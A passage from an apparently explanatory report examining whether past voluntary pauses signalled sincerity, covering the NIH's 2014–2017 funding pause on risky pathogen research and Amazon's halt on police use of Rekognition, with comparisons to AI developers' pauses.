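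The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause after more than three years, on 19 December 2017, when its parent department adopted a framework for reviewing such research. Much of that time went on process. The government's biosecurity advisers delivered their final recommendations in May 2016, and the pause lasted another 19 months.

The length of the NIH funding pause is weak evidence of anyone's sincerity, because the researchers who lost funding had not chosen the pause and could not restore the money themselves. The pause also narrowed over time. NIH director Francis Collins told *The New York Times* that it had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had later made exceptions for 10 of them. The pause's length does not reflect those exceptions. An AI developer could likewise gradually exempt half of its paused training runs and still truthfully say that its pause was in force.

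### Amazon's halt to police face recognition

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its face-recognition software, Rekognition. The company said it hoped the ban would give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules. Groups that used the software to find missing children and victims of human trafficking could keep using it.

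The next day, Microsoft made its own halt conditional, saying it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law governed the technology. Congress passed no such law in the following year, so Amazon had to decide again. In May 2021, it extended its halt until further notice without publicly explaining why.

Amazon's halt lasted far longer than any AI developer's pause in 2026, but it applied only to police use of one Rekognition feature, and Amazon continued to sell Rekognition to other customers. *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon, the best-known police user, was paying about $7 a month for its searches. Other departments may have paid more, and Amazon did not publish the total. If they paid similar amounts, Amazon could afford to continue the halt for decades, whether or not it was sincere.
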